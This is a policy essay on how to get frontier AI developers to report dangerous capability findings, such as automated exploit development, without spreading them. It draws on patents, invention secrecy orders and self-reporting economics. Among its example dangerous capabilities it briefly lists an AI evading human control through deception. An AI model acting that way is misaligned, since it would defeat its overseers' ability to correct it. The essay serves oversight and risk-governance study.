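# Disclosure in Return for Protection: How to Get Dangerous AI Capabilities Reported Without Spreading Them

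## Why developers stay silent, and what a report can give away

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving real help with a biological or cyber attack. The developer is usually the first to learn of such an ability, and for a while may be the only one. Governments, other developers and the people who defend power grids and hospitals would want to know about it. But reporting it has drawbacks for the developer, and a careless report could pass the ability on to people who would use it.

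Other fields have dealt with versions of this problem by offering something in return for disclosure. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for some years in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Some regulators promise immunity or confidentiality to people who report their own mistakes. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker time to fix it before they publish. Exclusive rights, immunity, confidentiality, compensation and time are all forms of protection, in the broad sense of whatever the discloser gets for disclosing. Whether such a bargain could work for AI depends first on what a developer would be reporting.

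### What counts as a finding

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm. There is no agreed list of such capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, borrowed its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for flaws, and evading human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that definitions like this are too vague. Vagueness can lead to too many reports or too few. A firm that fears liability for staying silent may report everything, while a firm unsure whether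 a safe harbor (a rule that shields it from liability if it meets stated conditions) covers a given report may report nothing.

Developers tend to discover dangerous capabilities in internal testing, often before release. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer evaluates a model partway through training and finds a leap in its ability to attack critical infrastructure. Something close to this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's biggest worry from its own tests was the model's ability to turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete attack.

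A dangerous capability differs from a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in a model's safeguards that someone could exploit, and from an incident, which is an event that caused harm or broke a control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, keeps separate categories for vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern" in its members' information-sharing agreement. Mythos Preview had no defect for Anthropic to patch. The model was very good at something, and a rival's next model might be equally good.

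The difference matters for the law because a duty to report incidents starts with an event, and a test result may come before anything has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends leaving early-warning signals and near-misses (events that could have become incidents but did not) mostly to voluntary channels, so that serious reports are not lost among the many that broad mandates would produce. This concern is reasonable, but it comes from the firms that the mandates would bind.

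### Existence, evidence, method

A finding has three layers: existence (the fact that a model has the capability), evidence (the test results that show it), and method (how to obtain or use the capability).

Anthropic has publicly disclosed some of these layers while withholding others. Its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), revealed the existence of an unreleased model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also gave evidence, including benchmark scores, a count of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The hash lets anyone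 check later that the document has not changed, but does not reveal its contents. Anthropic explained in a technical post that publishing details would have been irresponsible because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

Suppose a regulator had received only word of the capability's existence and the evidence for it. O'Brien and colleagues write that a government that learns of a dangerous capability could harden the electricity grid, order tests of other models trained at a similar scale, or press the developer to guard the model against theft. Officials can start on all of these without a working exploit. Only the maintainers of each flawed program needed the method, and only for their own program.

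A regulator may want to check the developer's test results independently, which makes the layers harder to keep apart. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Such tests require access to the model, but they need not require the recipe for training it.

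*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would also give governments details of architecture, data and training techniques, arguing that officials cannot regulate what they do not understand. Rival developers would get a description of the hazard without those details. However, the biological test results shared with rivals would include how testers fine-tuned the model and which tools they attached to it, which reveals part of how to produce the capability.

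### What a report costs

The most obvious risk of reporting is the regulator's reaction. A developer that reports a frightening test result invites questions, delays and perhaps restrictions that a quieter competitor avoids. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish summaries and reserve sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. They concede that the regulator may still find the developer's practices concerning.

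Disclosing safety information may also increase a developer's exposure to liability, according to Kolt and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues point out that testing a model can itself be illegal. A tester who prompts a model into inferring nuclear secrets may have broken the laws on handling them, and the surest way to verify that a model can design a controlled substance is to make the substance.

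A report can also give away commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that even describing how an internal model relates to public ones could reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model's release. They also worry that news of a firm shifting much of its computing power to internal use could push competing developers to speed up their own automated research.

A report helps rivals more the further behind they are. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cites a source as saying that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI can have learned little from the announcement about what was possible. A developer a year behind would have learned more. Firms also don't want to take on these disadvantages alone, which is why Kolt and colleagues count the lack of any assurance that competitors will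 also report as a separate deterrent.

Lastly, a developer may stay silent because it trusts its own security but doubts the recipient's ability to prevent leaks. However, the first leak about Mythos came from its developer, Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in March, before the model was announced, that a draft blog post was in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. In the draft, the company named the model and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

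### When reporting pays

Put these costs together and call the total C. Let P be the value of the protection on offer, d the chance that someone discovers the finding if the developer keeps quiet, and F the penalty in that case. A developer that cares only about its own costs reports when

C − P < d × F

In a hypothetical case, reporting costs a firm 30, the protection is worth 20, and the penalty is 50 if the firm stays silent and is discovered. Reporting then has a net cost of 10. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of 5, so the firm stays silent. At 25%, the expected cost of silence is 12.5, so the firm reports. The two options cost the same at 20%. If a government cannot raise the chance of discovery above 10%, it would have to raise the value of the protection above 25 or the penalty above 100 for the firm to report.

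The reasoning comes from law and economics. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who decide whether to commit a harmful act and then whether to confess. Anyone who does not confess has a probability p of being examined by an authority, which fines the guilty an amount s. Anyone who confesses pays r and is not examined. The guilty confess only if r is no more than p × s. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, offenders expect to pay the same as they would without the option to confess, so the same people offend, but the authority saves the expense of examining those who confess.

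The discount for confessing, s(1 − p), should therefore grow as detection gets less likely. With a fine (s) of 50 and a 25% chance of detection (p), a confessor should pay no more than 12.5. At a 10% chance, the maximum falls to 5. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real legal systems often gave too small a discount, even where the chance of punishment was well below one.

The AI case is harder than their model, in which the authority sets r and can always choose a value that makes confession worthwhile. A regulator can waive its own fines, but much of what a developer loses by reporting comes from rivals, customers and private lawsuits. Leniency alone may therefore leave C too high, so the protection must also shield the developer from those other parties.

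A developer can also avoid having anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell mention firms that fail to report because they do not know that a chemical they use is a regulated toxin. An AI developer can choose to stay ignorant by testing less, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may encourage this. So a penalty for silence probably needs to be paired with a duty to test.

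Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people stay silent in practice because the discount is too small, because they underestimate the risk, or because they know that detection is unlikely in their own case. The third explanation looks the most worrying for AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if officials have no visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without their knowing it existed. Voluntary promises do not solve this problem. Under one developer's published policy, the firm "aims to" share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous threshold and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked this language down as vague.

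Still, d can change. Employees can reveal the capability, government testers can find it, and a rival may report the same capability in its own model, after which a regulator knows what to ask other developers. *The Closing Window* recommends mandatory reporting together with whistleblower protection.

### How a finding spreads

Every recipient is another place from which a report can leak. If each of n recipients has an independent chance q of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

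1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, which is again only an illustration, ten recipients give about an 18% chance of a leak and fifty give about 64%. Halving either q or the list of fifty lowers the 64% to roughly 40%. A list of fifty is realistic, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations. Real recipients are not independent, though. Those who keep the report on one shared system will either all leak it or all keep it secret, which lowers the chance of at least one leak, while those who forward it to contractors add recipients whom nobody counted.

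The kind of information that gets out matters as much as whether any gets out. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without any details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one.

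The method layer of a capability finding is mostly a data hazard. The existence layer is an idea hazard, which is usually smaller but not zero, so a report that leaves out the method entirely can still reveal something hazardous. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to a potent possibility is risky even when the facts are already public. He also says that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy infers that the secret is worth having.

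These risks have to be weighed against the benefits of disclosure to defenders. The case for disclosure is strong in software, where researchers routinely publish flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether AI could adopt the same practice. It compares how much a publication helps attackers, who might have found the knowledge anyway or might be unable to use it, with how much it helps defenders, who need a fix that exists and is easy to distribute. Software usually meets both of the defenders' needs, since a patch often takes only weeks to write and then installs automatically over the internet.

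In other fields, disclosure helps defenders less. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe placed much of AI closer to these cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases.

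They were writing about research papers in the days of GPT-2, an early text generator, and their conclusion fits some of today's findings better than others. A cyber capability like that of Mythos Preview targets software, which can be fixed, so telling maintainers about the flaws clearly helps. But over 99% of the flaws were unpatched at the time of the announcement, so full publication would have armed attackers long before the fixes arrived. A biological capability may have no fix to wait for, which strengthens the case for keeping the method to very few people.

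### Five questions for every case

Any scheme that trades protection for disclosure, whether for inventions, pathogens or AI models, has to settle the same five matters:

1. What is disclosed: existence, evidence, method, or some mixture?
2. To whom? Each added recipient may be able to act on the report, and may also leak it.
3. What does the discloser get in return, and does it offset the costs that the discloser actually fears?
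4. What keeps the information from spreading beyond the people who need it?
5. What happens to those who stay silent, and how likely is anyone to find out?

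## Patents and the reward for publishing

Economists call the difficulty of selling an idea Arrow's paradox. The buyer can't tell what the idea is worth until the seller explains it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that a buyer who hasn't heard the idea may judge it by the average past value of similar ideas. Suppose a chemist truthfully claims to know a process that would save a dye factory $1 million, but only one in ten such claims is true. The factory can use the process for free if the chemist explains it, and should offer no more than $100,000 if the chemist keeps the details secret.

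An enforceable right solves this problem. If the law forbids the factory from using the process without permission, the chemist can explain it in full, the factory can check that it works, and they can agree on a price of up to $1 million. Arrow accepted this but doubted that legal rights could ever cover information completely. Using an idea tends to reveal it, employees take it to new jobs, and it is hard to define where one piece of information ends and a similar one begins.

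### From filing to expiry

A patent is a right of this kind, which the inventor receives in exchange for publishing. Under the U.S. Code, a patent application must describe the invention, and how to make and use it, clearly enough for a person skilled in the field to do the same. Readers may have to experiment a little, but not unduly, a test that the U.S. patent office (USPTO) takes from a 1916 Supreme Court decision. Inventors need not know why their inventions work, and Seymore (2019) complains in *Patenting the Unexplained* that this makes some patents uninformative. Of existence, evidence and method, a patent application has to contain the method.

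The USPTO keeps a patent application confidential until 18 months after filing, then publishes it. Applicants can opt out by certifying that they will not seek protection in countries that publish at 18 months, as the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* explains. Their applications stay confidential unless the office grants a patent.

Meanwhile, an examiner decides whether the invention deserves a patent. If it does, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling it until 20 years after filing, even if they invented it independently. Examination often takes longer than 18 months, so the law also lets owners claim reasonable royalties for use between publication and grant, if the published claims are substantially the same as the granted ones. An applicant whose application fails after publication has disclosed the invention without getting any protection in return.

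The pressure on inventors to disclose comes from competitors rather than fines, since an inventor who waits may find that someone else has filed first.

In a 1974 case, the Supreme Court described "17 years of exclusive use", the patent term at the time, as the "high price" the government pays for disclosure. Many commentators reply that inventors would have disclosed most patented inventions anyway. This objection has some merit, since selling a new corkscrew reveals how it works and its inventor therefore loses little by patenting it, while an inventor who can keep a process secret has a reason not to file. Ouellette's *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012) argues, contrary to the court, that the law requires disclosure because it grants patents, rather than granting patents to obtain disclosure.

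### Whether anyone learns from patents

Ouellette, a legal scholar with a doctorate in physics, surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers and summarized the results for IPWatchdog (2013), a patent law site. Of the researchers, 64% had read patents, and 60% of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons found useful technical information. One respondent trusted patents more than journal articles, saying that academics deliberately leave out essential steps. But only 38% of patent readers thought they could reproduce what they had read. Ouellette and some former colleagues then examined specific nanotechnology patents. They found useful material that was missing from the scientific literature, but also many descriptions with too little detail to follow.

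Critics had also argued that researchers avoid reading patents because knowingly infringing one can increase the damages they owe. Only 3 of the 211 seemed to avoid patents for this reason. A reader of the article doubted the figure, arguing that people who know about the rule also know not to admit that it keeps them from reading patents.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) uses a change in US law to study whether publication changes what inventors do, which a survey can't show. Until November 2000, the US patent office published nothing before granting a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 act introduced the 18-month rule, although 26 Nobel laureates told the Senate that it would harm inventors. The paper's 2023 journal version estimates that the act sped up disclosure by about a year and a half.

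The researchers compared 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with "twin" applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office, which had always published at 18 months. If US patents changed after the reform and their twins did not, the reform was the likely cause. Later patents cited the US patents 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25–29% sooner. Near-identical inventions became less common, which suggests that firms were wasting less effort duplicating one another's work. Firms for which the reform sped up publication most also raised their research spending, by 4% for each additional standard deviation of exposure (about 16 months of earlier publication).

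Hegde and colleagues say that American inventors often didn't read the European twin, even though they could, and that the effect was larger when the twin was in Japanese. A separate study of licensing, *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018), supports Arrow's reasoning more directly. In it, Hegde and Luo found that biomedical licensing deals happened about 10 months sooner after the reform, with many more of them struck soon after publication and before grant.

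These results are good news for ordinary inventions, but for a dangerous capability, more and earlier follow-on work is the harm that a reporting scheme has to prevent. Kong, Dulleck and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic metrics for patent disclosure*, point out that studies of publication cannot show whether rivals responded to the technical details or merely to the news that someone had filed. If the news alone was enough, withholding the method of a dangerous capability would slow imitators less than one might hope.

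Kong and colleagues also looked for signs that applicants reveal as little as they can. They applied 64 measures of reading difficulty to 40,949 US applications in nanotechnology, batteries and electricity. Corporate applications were harder to read than university ones by 0.4 standard deviations, and took 1.1 to 1.6 more years of education to understand. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is at least partly intentional, because the gap was wider among experienced applicants, and because companies that license their patents, and so want people to understand them, wrote more readable applications than other companies. One apparent technique is to hide the best version of the invention among many examples. Some of the gap may be unintentional, though, because university applications often borrow text from academic papers.

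Applicants can get away with this because hardly anyone checks. *Examining Patent Disclosures* (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026) uses interviews, public records and decisions to show that examiners and courts concentrate on whether an invention is new and largely overlook whether the instructions work. Examiners have little time or incentive to look harder. Generative AI could worsen the problem by producing plausible but wrong applications in bulk. In *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, Masur and Ouellette (2025) worry that people who have invented nothing will use it to obtain patents without teaching anything in return. An AI regulator that granted immunity for reports without testing them could expect similarly poor disclosures.

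### Why the bargain fails for dangerous capabilities

US law grants patents for things like processes, machines and materials, not for test results, so a developer can't patent the finding that its model can break into a power company's network. The developer could try to patent the training technique behind that capability, but would then have to publish the technique, which is the information that most needs to stay secret.

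Patent publication also reaches the wrong audience, because it informs everyone at once, including hostile governments. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) describes patent filings as the world's largest database of open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence gathered from public material. If Anthropic had filed a patent application on the day it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the application would not have been published until October 2027. That would be far too late for the people defending hospitals, and the method might still be dangerous.

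Patents are better suited to some related work, such as new tests for dangerous capabilities and new safeguards. A developer may be able to patent these, and their spread is usually welcome.

Developers can also avoid disclosure entirely by relying on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. This protection requires no application and has no expiry date. But the law only stops people who steal the secret or break a confidence, so a rival who discovers the same thing independently may use it. Surveys that Hegde and colleagues cite suggest that innovative firms generally prefer secrecy to patents. Only about 8% of patent applicants opt out of early publication, but that figure excludes inventors who never applied.

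AI companies use both patents and trade secrets. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) covers a worldwide count of AI patents, which shows that the field is willing to patent but not how much the leading developers keep secret. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say that companies are turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees, partly because AI technology has relatively little other intellectual property protection. A developer deciding whether to report a capability already has the protection of secrecy, and reporting puts that protection at risk unless the recipient has a duty of confidence.

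### Patents as a restraint

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so the owner can use it to hold a technology back. The Broad Institute, a research center that holds important patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, has done this through its licenses. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes its 2016 agreement with the seed company Monsanto. Monsanto could use CRISPR on crops, but could not make sterile seeds, do research toward commercial tobacco products, or build gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. An earlier Broad license barred the company Editas Medicine from modifying human embryos.

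Guerrini and colleagues see several advantages over regulation. A single owner can act without waiting for consensus, courts can enforce the terms, and lawmakers have until the patent expires to write proper rules. They concede that restrictions make a license less valuable, so an owner who needs the money may not impose them. Jacob Sherkow, a co-author, says in Progress Educational Trust's *Human germline genome editing could be curbed by patent law* that the approach relies on private interests to police the social harms of private activity. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society proposes that governments, rather than private owners, use the patent system this way, and cites the atom bomb as a precedent.

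The biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed something closer to a reporting scheme. He wanted to use gene-drive patents to make laboratories disclose their experiments before starting them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016). Laboratories that refused would have to work on something else. He had reason to worry, because a California laboratory had independently built a gene drive in fruit flies with imperfect safety controls. Biologists often keep their plans secret for fear that someone will publish first, but Esvelt reported that most would accept openness if everyone else did too. Enforcement was the obstacle, because universities traditionally ignore patents in basic research, and Sherkow warned that Esvelt might have to sue people to make them comply.

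Others have suggested something similar for AI. *How to troll for good*, a forum post, summarizes a proposal to combine copyleft licensing with the business model of patent trolls. A copyleft license applies its conditions to everything built on the licensed work, and patent trolls are firms that make money by suing over patents rather than by making products. *Patent trolling to save the world*, an informal post by someone who admits to knowing little patent law, proposes patenting dangerous technologies to block them.

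A commenter replied that large technology companies defend themselves against such suits by building up their own patents. AI developers under attack might therefore start publishing inventions they now keep secret. The post's author found this convincing and gave up the idea for AI. In *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, a commenter who holds software patents raises what looks like the harder problem. If a developer secretly uses a patented training method inside its own data centers, the patent's owner will never know whom to sue.

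### What carries over

Arrow's paradox applies to regulators as well as to buyers. Suppose a developer offers to explain an alarming finding to a regulator in return for immunity. The regulator cannot judge how much immunity the finding deserves without hearing it, but once the regulator has heard it, the developer has nothing left to bargain with. Patent law avoids this problem by fixing the terms in advance for every inventor. A safe harbor for AI findings would need to do the same, although fixed terms would be too generous for some findings and not generous enough for others.

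A patent's filing date also gives an inventor an enforceable claim to have been first, which makes it safer to tell others. An AI developer could use a dated report to prove that it came forward before a leak or a rival's announcement. If the law also penalized recipients for using a report to build the capability themselves, telling a rival would give it less of an advantage. But Esvelt's difficulty and the closed data center both suggest that such a rule would be hard to enforce. Credit also doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits or an alarmed regulator, so on its own it would probably persuade few developers to report.

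A claim can be dated without being published. Governments can order an inventor's patent application to stay secret, and a developer can use hashes to date a finding without revealing it, as Anthropic did.

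## Secrecy orders on inventions

In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. He imagined an element whose atoms give off two neutrons for each one they absorb, so that every reaction sets off more. Szilard saw that this could lead to a bomb and wanted to keep the patent secret, which British law allowed if he assigned it to the armed forces. The War Office turned him down in 1935 because it saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted in 1936, and Britain did not publish the patent until 1949.

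The secret patent kept Szilard's account from spreading, but it couldn't stop others from making the same discovery. By early 1939, several laboratories were testing whether splitting uranium released extra neutrons. Szilard asked them to hold back their results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Officials can also fail to recognize what an inventor is offering them, as the War Office did when it refused Szilard's offer, at a time when he did not yet know which element would work.

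The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the United States impose the same secrecy on inventors who have not asked for it. The inventor still describes the invention in full, as in an ordinary patent application, but only the government reads the description.

### How an order works

The U.S. patent office screens every application. If publication might harm national security, the office shows the application to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or another agency that the president has designated. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires everyone there who reads the application to sign a dated acknowledgment, which leaves a record of who could have leaked it. If the agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, even if it disagrees. Inventors can't avoid this review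 by filing abroad, because they need a license to file there until six months after they file in the U.S.

The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes secrecy orders of varying strictness. The mildest lets the applicant use and share the technical data widely, and file for patents in certain countries, as long as doing so isn't an illegal export. Another, for classified material, lets the applicant share the invention under the usual rules for classified information. A general secrecy order covers everything else.

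An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by certifying that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders continue without renewal. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 that kept orders in force for nearly three decades, so the yearly review did not really begin until 1979.

Applicants can petition the government to let them tell particular people about the invention, or to modify or lift the order. The patent office forwards these petitions to the responsible defense agency, and expects only about 20 requests a year to disclose or modify and five to lift. An applicant can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But according to *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, an inventor can't ask a court to lift the order.

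Anyone who knowingly and willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The patent office can also declare the application abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation. The fine would be too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might strongly deter its employees.

### How often the government uses them

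The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, publishes the patent office's figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government imposed 45 new orders in fiscal 2020, 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356.

Hansen reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force for fiscal 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a web page dated 2024 that includes later figures, gives the same total and counts 102 new orders and 30 rescissions. Neither source is official, but their numbers are consistent with the earlier official total of 6,471, since adding 102 and subtracting 30 gives 6,543.

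Most secrecy orders apply to work in which the government already has a stake. Officials call orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. There were 53 of these in fiscal 2007, 25 in 2023, none in 2024 and, according to Hansen, 18 in 2025.

Secrecy orders are therefore rare. The USPTO (2026) received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, which works out to roughly one new order for every 4,700 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders a year, which looks too low for recent years. It also cites a former Commissioner of Patents as saying that only a few dozen of some 10,000 employees work on secrecy, so the screening also costs little.

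The Federation of American Scientists (2018) wrote that most inventions under secrecy orders seemed to have military uses, but that the government had not released its current criteria for issuing them. An AI developer thinking of filing a patent application would have trouble predicting whether it would lead to an order.

### Compensation

The inventor's protection is a right to claim money afterwards for harm done by the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor can submit the claim to the agency that asked for the order once the patent office says it would otherwise have granted the patent, according to *MPEP § 120*, BlueIron IP's annotated copy of the patent office's manual.

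If the two sides can't settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Suppose an agency values the loss at $1 million and the inventor values it at $4 million. The agency can pay at most $750,000 without a settlement, and the inventor has to prove the other $3.25 million in court.

Inventors have difficulty proving their losses from a secrecy order. James Constant, who had invented a radar tracking system, was under an order from 1969 to 1971 and said that he had lost financing, licensing deals and chances to demonstrate the system because of it. In 1980 the U.S. Court of Claims held that losses like these could support a claim, but after a trial he received nothing because the court found his evidence speculative. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* calls the problem a Catch-22 because the best evidence of an invention's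 value comes from customers, investors and licensees, whom the order forbids the inventor to approach. In 1994 a court ruled in *Hornback v. United States* that inventors cannot sue for an unconstitutional taking of their property instead.

A few inventors get paid for the secrecy imposed on them. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles, came under an order in 2009 and sued in 2014. The government settled before trial for $63,000 and lifted the secrecy.

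A frontier developer would have better evidence than Constant had, because it has paying customers and published prices. But its losses could be far larger, and it would bear them for years before a court ruled. A right to sue later does little to offset the costs that make developers reluctant to report.

### What secrecy costs, and whether it works

The government used secrecy orders most heavily before the 1951 act. During the Second World War it issued more than 11,000, on about one in 25 applications, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Reviewers from four agencies read the applications. One vote was enough to impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree to lift one early. In November 1945, the patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

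Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. The first part of the study compares firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms were less likely to keep patenting in a field when the government had made a larger share of their wartime applications in that field secret, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of this difference.

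Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross leans toward the view that they stopped inventing, because large firms would have been more likely than small ones to switch from patents to trade secrets. Still, officials who met in August 1945 to discuss a peacetime program worried that it would lead inventors to hide their work. For AI, hidden work is the more troubling possibility, because a developer that stops filing also stops telling the government anything.

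Gross also studied how secrecy affected later inventors by comparing applications from 1940, which could stay secret for five years, with those from 1945, which could stay secret only for months. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for how ordinary patents of the same year and field had fared. The citations lost to longer secrecy were mainly ones that would have come from patents filed three or four years later, so inventors did eventually build on the ideas, but only after the loss of what Gross calls a generation of follow-on work. Products based on secret patents were also late. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogs, compared with almost none from secret patents.

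Gross tested whether the orders kept secrets by tracing 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than the others in the text of other patents or in the books Google has scanned. Use of the secret patents' stems jumped after the orders ended. This is good evidence that the program kept ideas out of print, though other wartime security measures helped. It is weaker evidence about espionage, which leaves no trace in books. Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained anyway.

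De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied the 1951 act in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identifying 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had spent time under a secrecy order. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they looked at citations to the earlier patents that the secret inventions had built on. They matched each earlier patent with another of the same age and field that had collected the same number of citations, but that an ordinary invention had built on. If secrecy made no difference, both should have kept collecting citations at the same rate.

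Where a secrecy order lasted at least three years, the patents behind secret inventions received 1.35 fewer citations while it was in force, a drop of 41% from the average of 3.31. Five years after the secret patent came out, the shortfall was 45%. A statistical model better suited to counts estimated the drop during the order at 29%, which is still large. Orders of less than a year had no measurable effect, as one would expect, because the patent office at the time usually took more than a year to publish an ordinary patent.

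A long order therefore seems to slow imitators down, which a scheme for dangerous capabilities would also need to do. But most of the follow-on work happened anyway, so secrecy delays the danger without removing it. Some of the lost work may also have been defensive, and citation counts can't be used to distinguish it from work on weapons.

### The cryptographers

In the spring of 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. One was an enciphering device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners hoped to sell to people who wanted private telephone calls. Davida's university protested and Nicolai's group went to the press. The government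 lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's later that year.

Secrecy orders were poorly suited to controlling cryptography research, since most academic cryptographers published papers and never filed for patents. The NSA turned to persuasion and urged the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to convene a study group, which included Davida. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but an author who disagreed could still publish. Davida dissented, arguing that restraints on cryptography research were unnecessary and harmful.

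Some researchers submitted papers for voluntary review during the 1980s. This system reached people the patent office never saw and avoided a court fight, but it offered authors little in return, and those who didn't submit their papers lost nothing. It is also fortunate that the NSA did not get its way in 1978, because open cryptography now protects banking and private messages. The agency was best placed to judge the danger of publication, but it had its own reasons for wanting other people's codes to be weak.

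### Secrecy orders and AI findings

Suppose a developer invents a training technique that makes models much better at breaking into computer networks, and applies to patent it. The application would give the government the full method. Defense agencies could start protecting military networks, and a secrecy order would keep the technique from being published. A secrecy order therefore handles two of the hardest parts of the problem well, informing the state and preventing spread.

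However, the developer does not have to apply for a patent. It can keep the technique as a trade secret, and it could not have patented the test results anyway. In the earlier analysis of when reporting is worthwhile, this means the penalty for silence, F, is zero. The developer will file only if it expects the patent to be worth more than the costs of filing, and the chance of a secrecy order lowers the patent's value. Developers with the most alarming techniques have the most reason to expect an order, so they also have the most reason not to file.

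An order may also do little to control models built with the secret technique. The act's criminal penalty covers publishing, disclosing and filing abroad, so a developer might be free to keep training models with the technique, and thieves could still steal them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes the act more broadly, as a power to stop inventors from even using their inventions. An order also does not bind a rival that finds the technique independently, as Joliot's group did with the neutrons.

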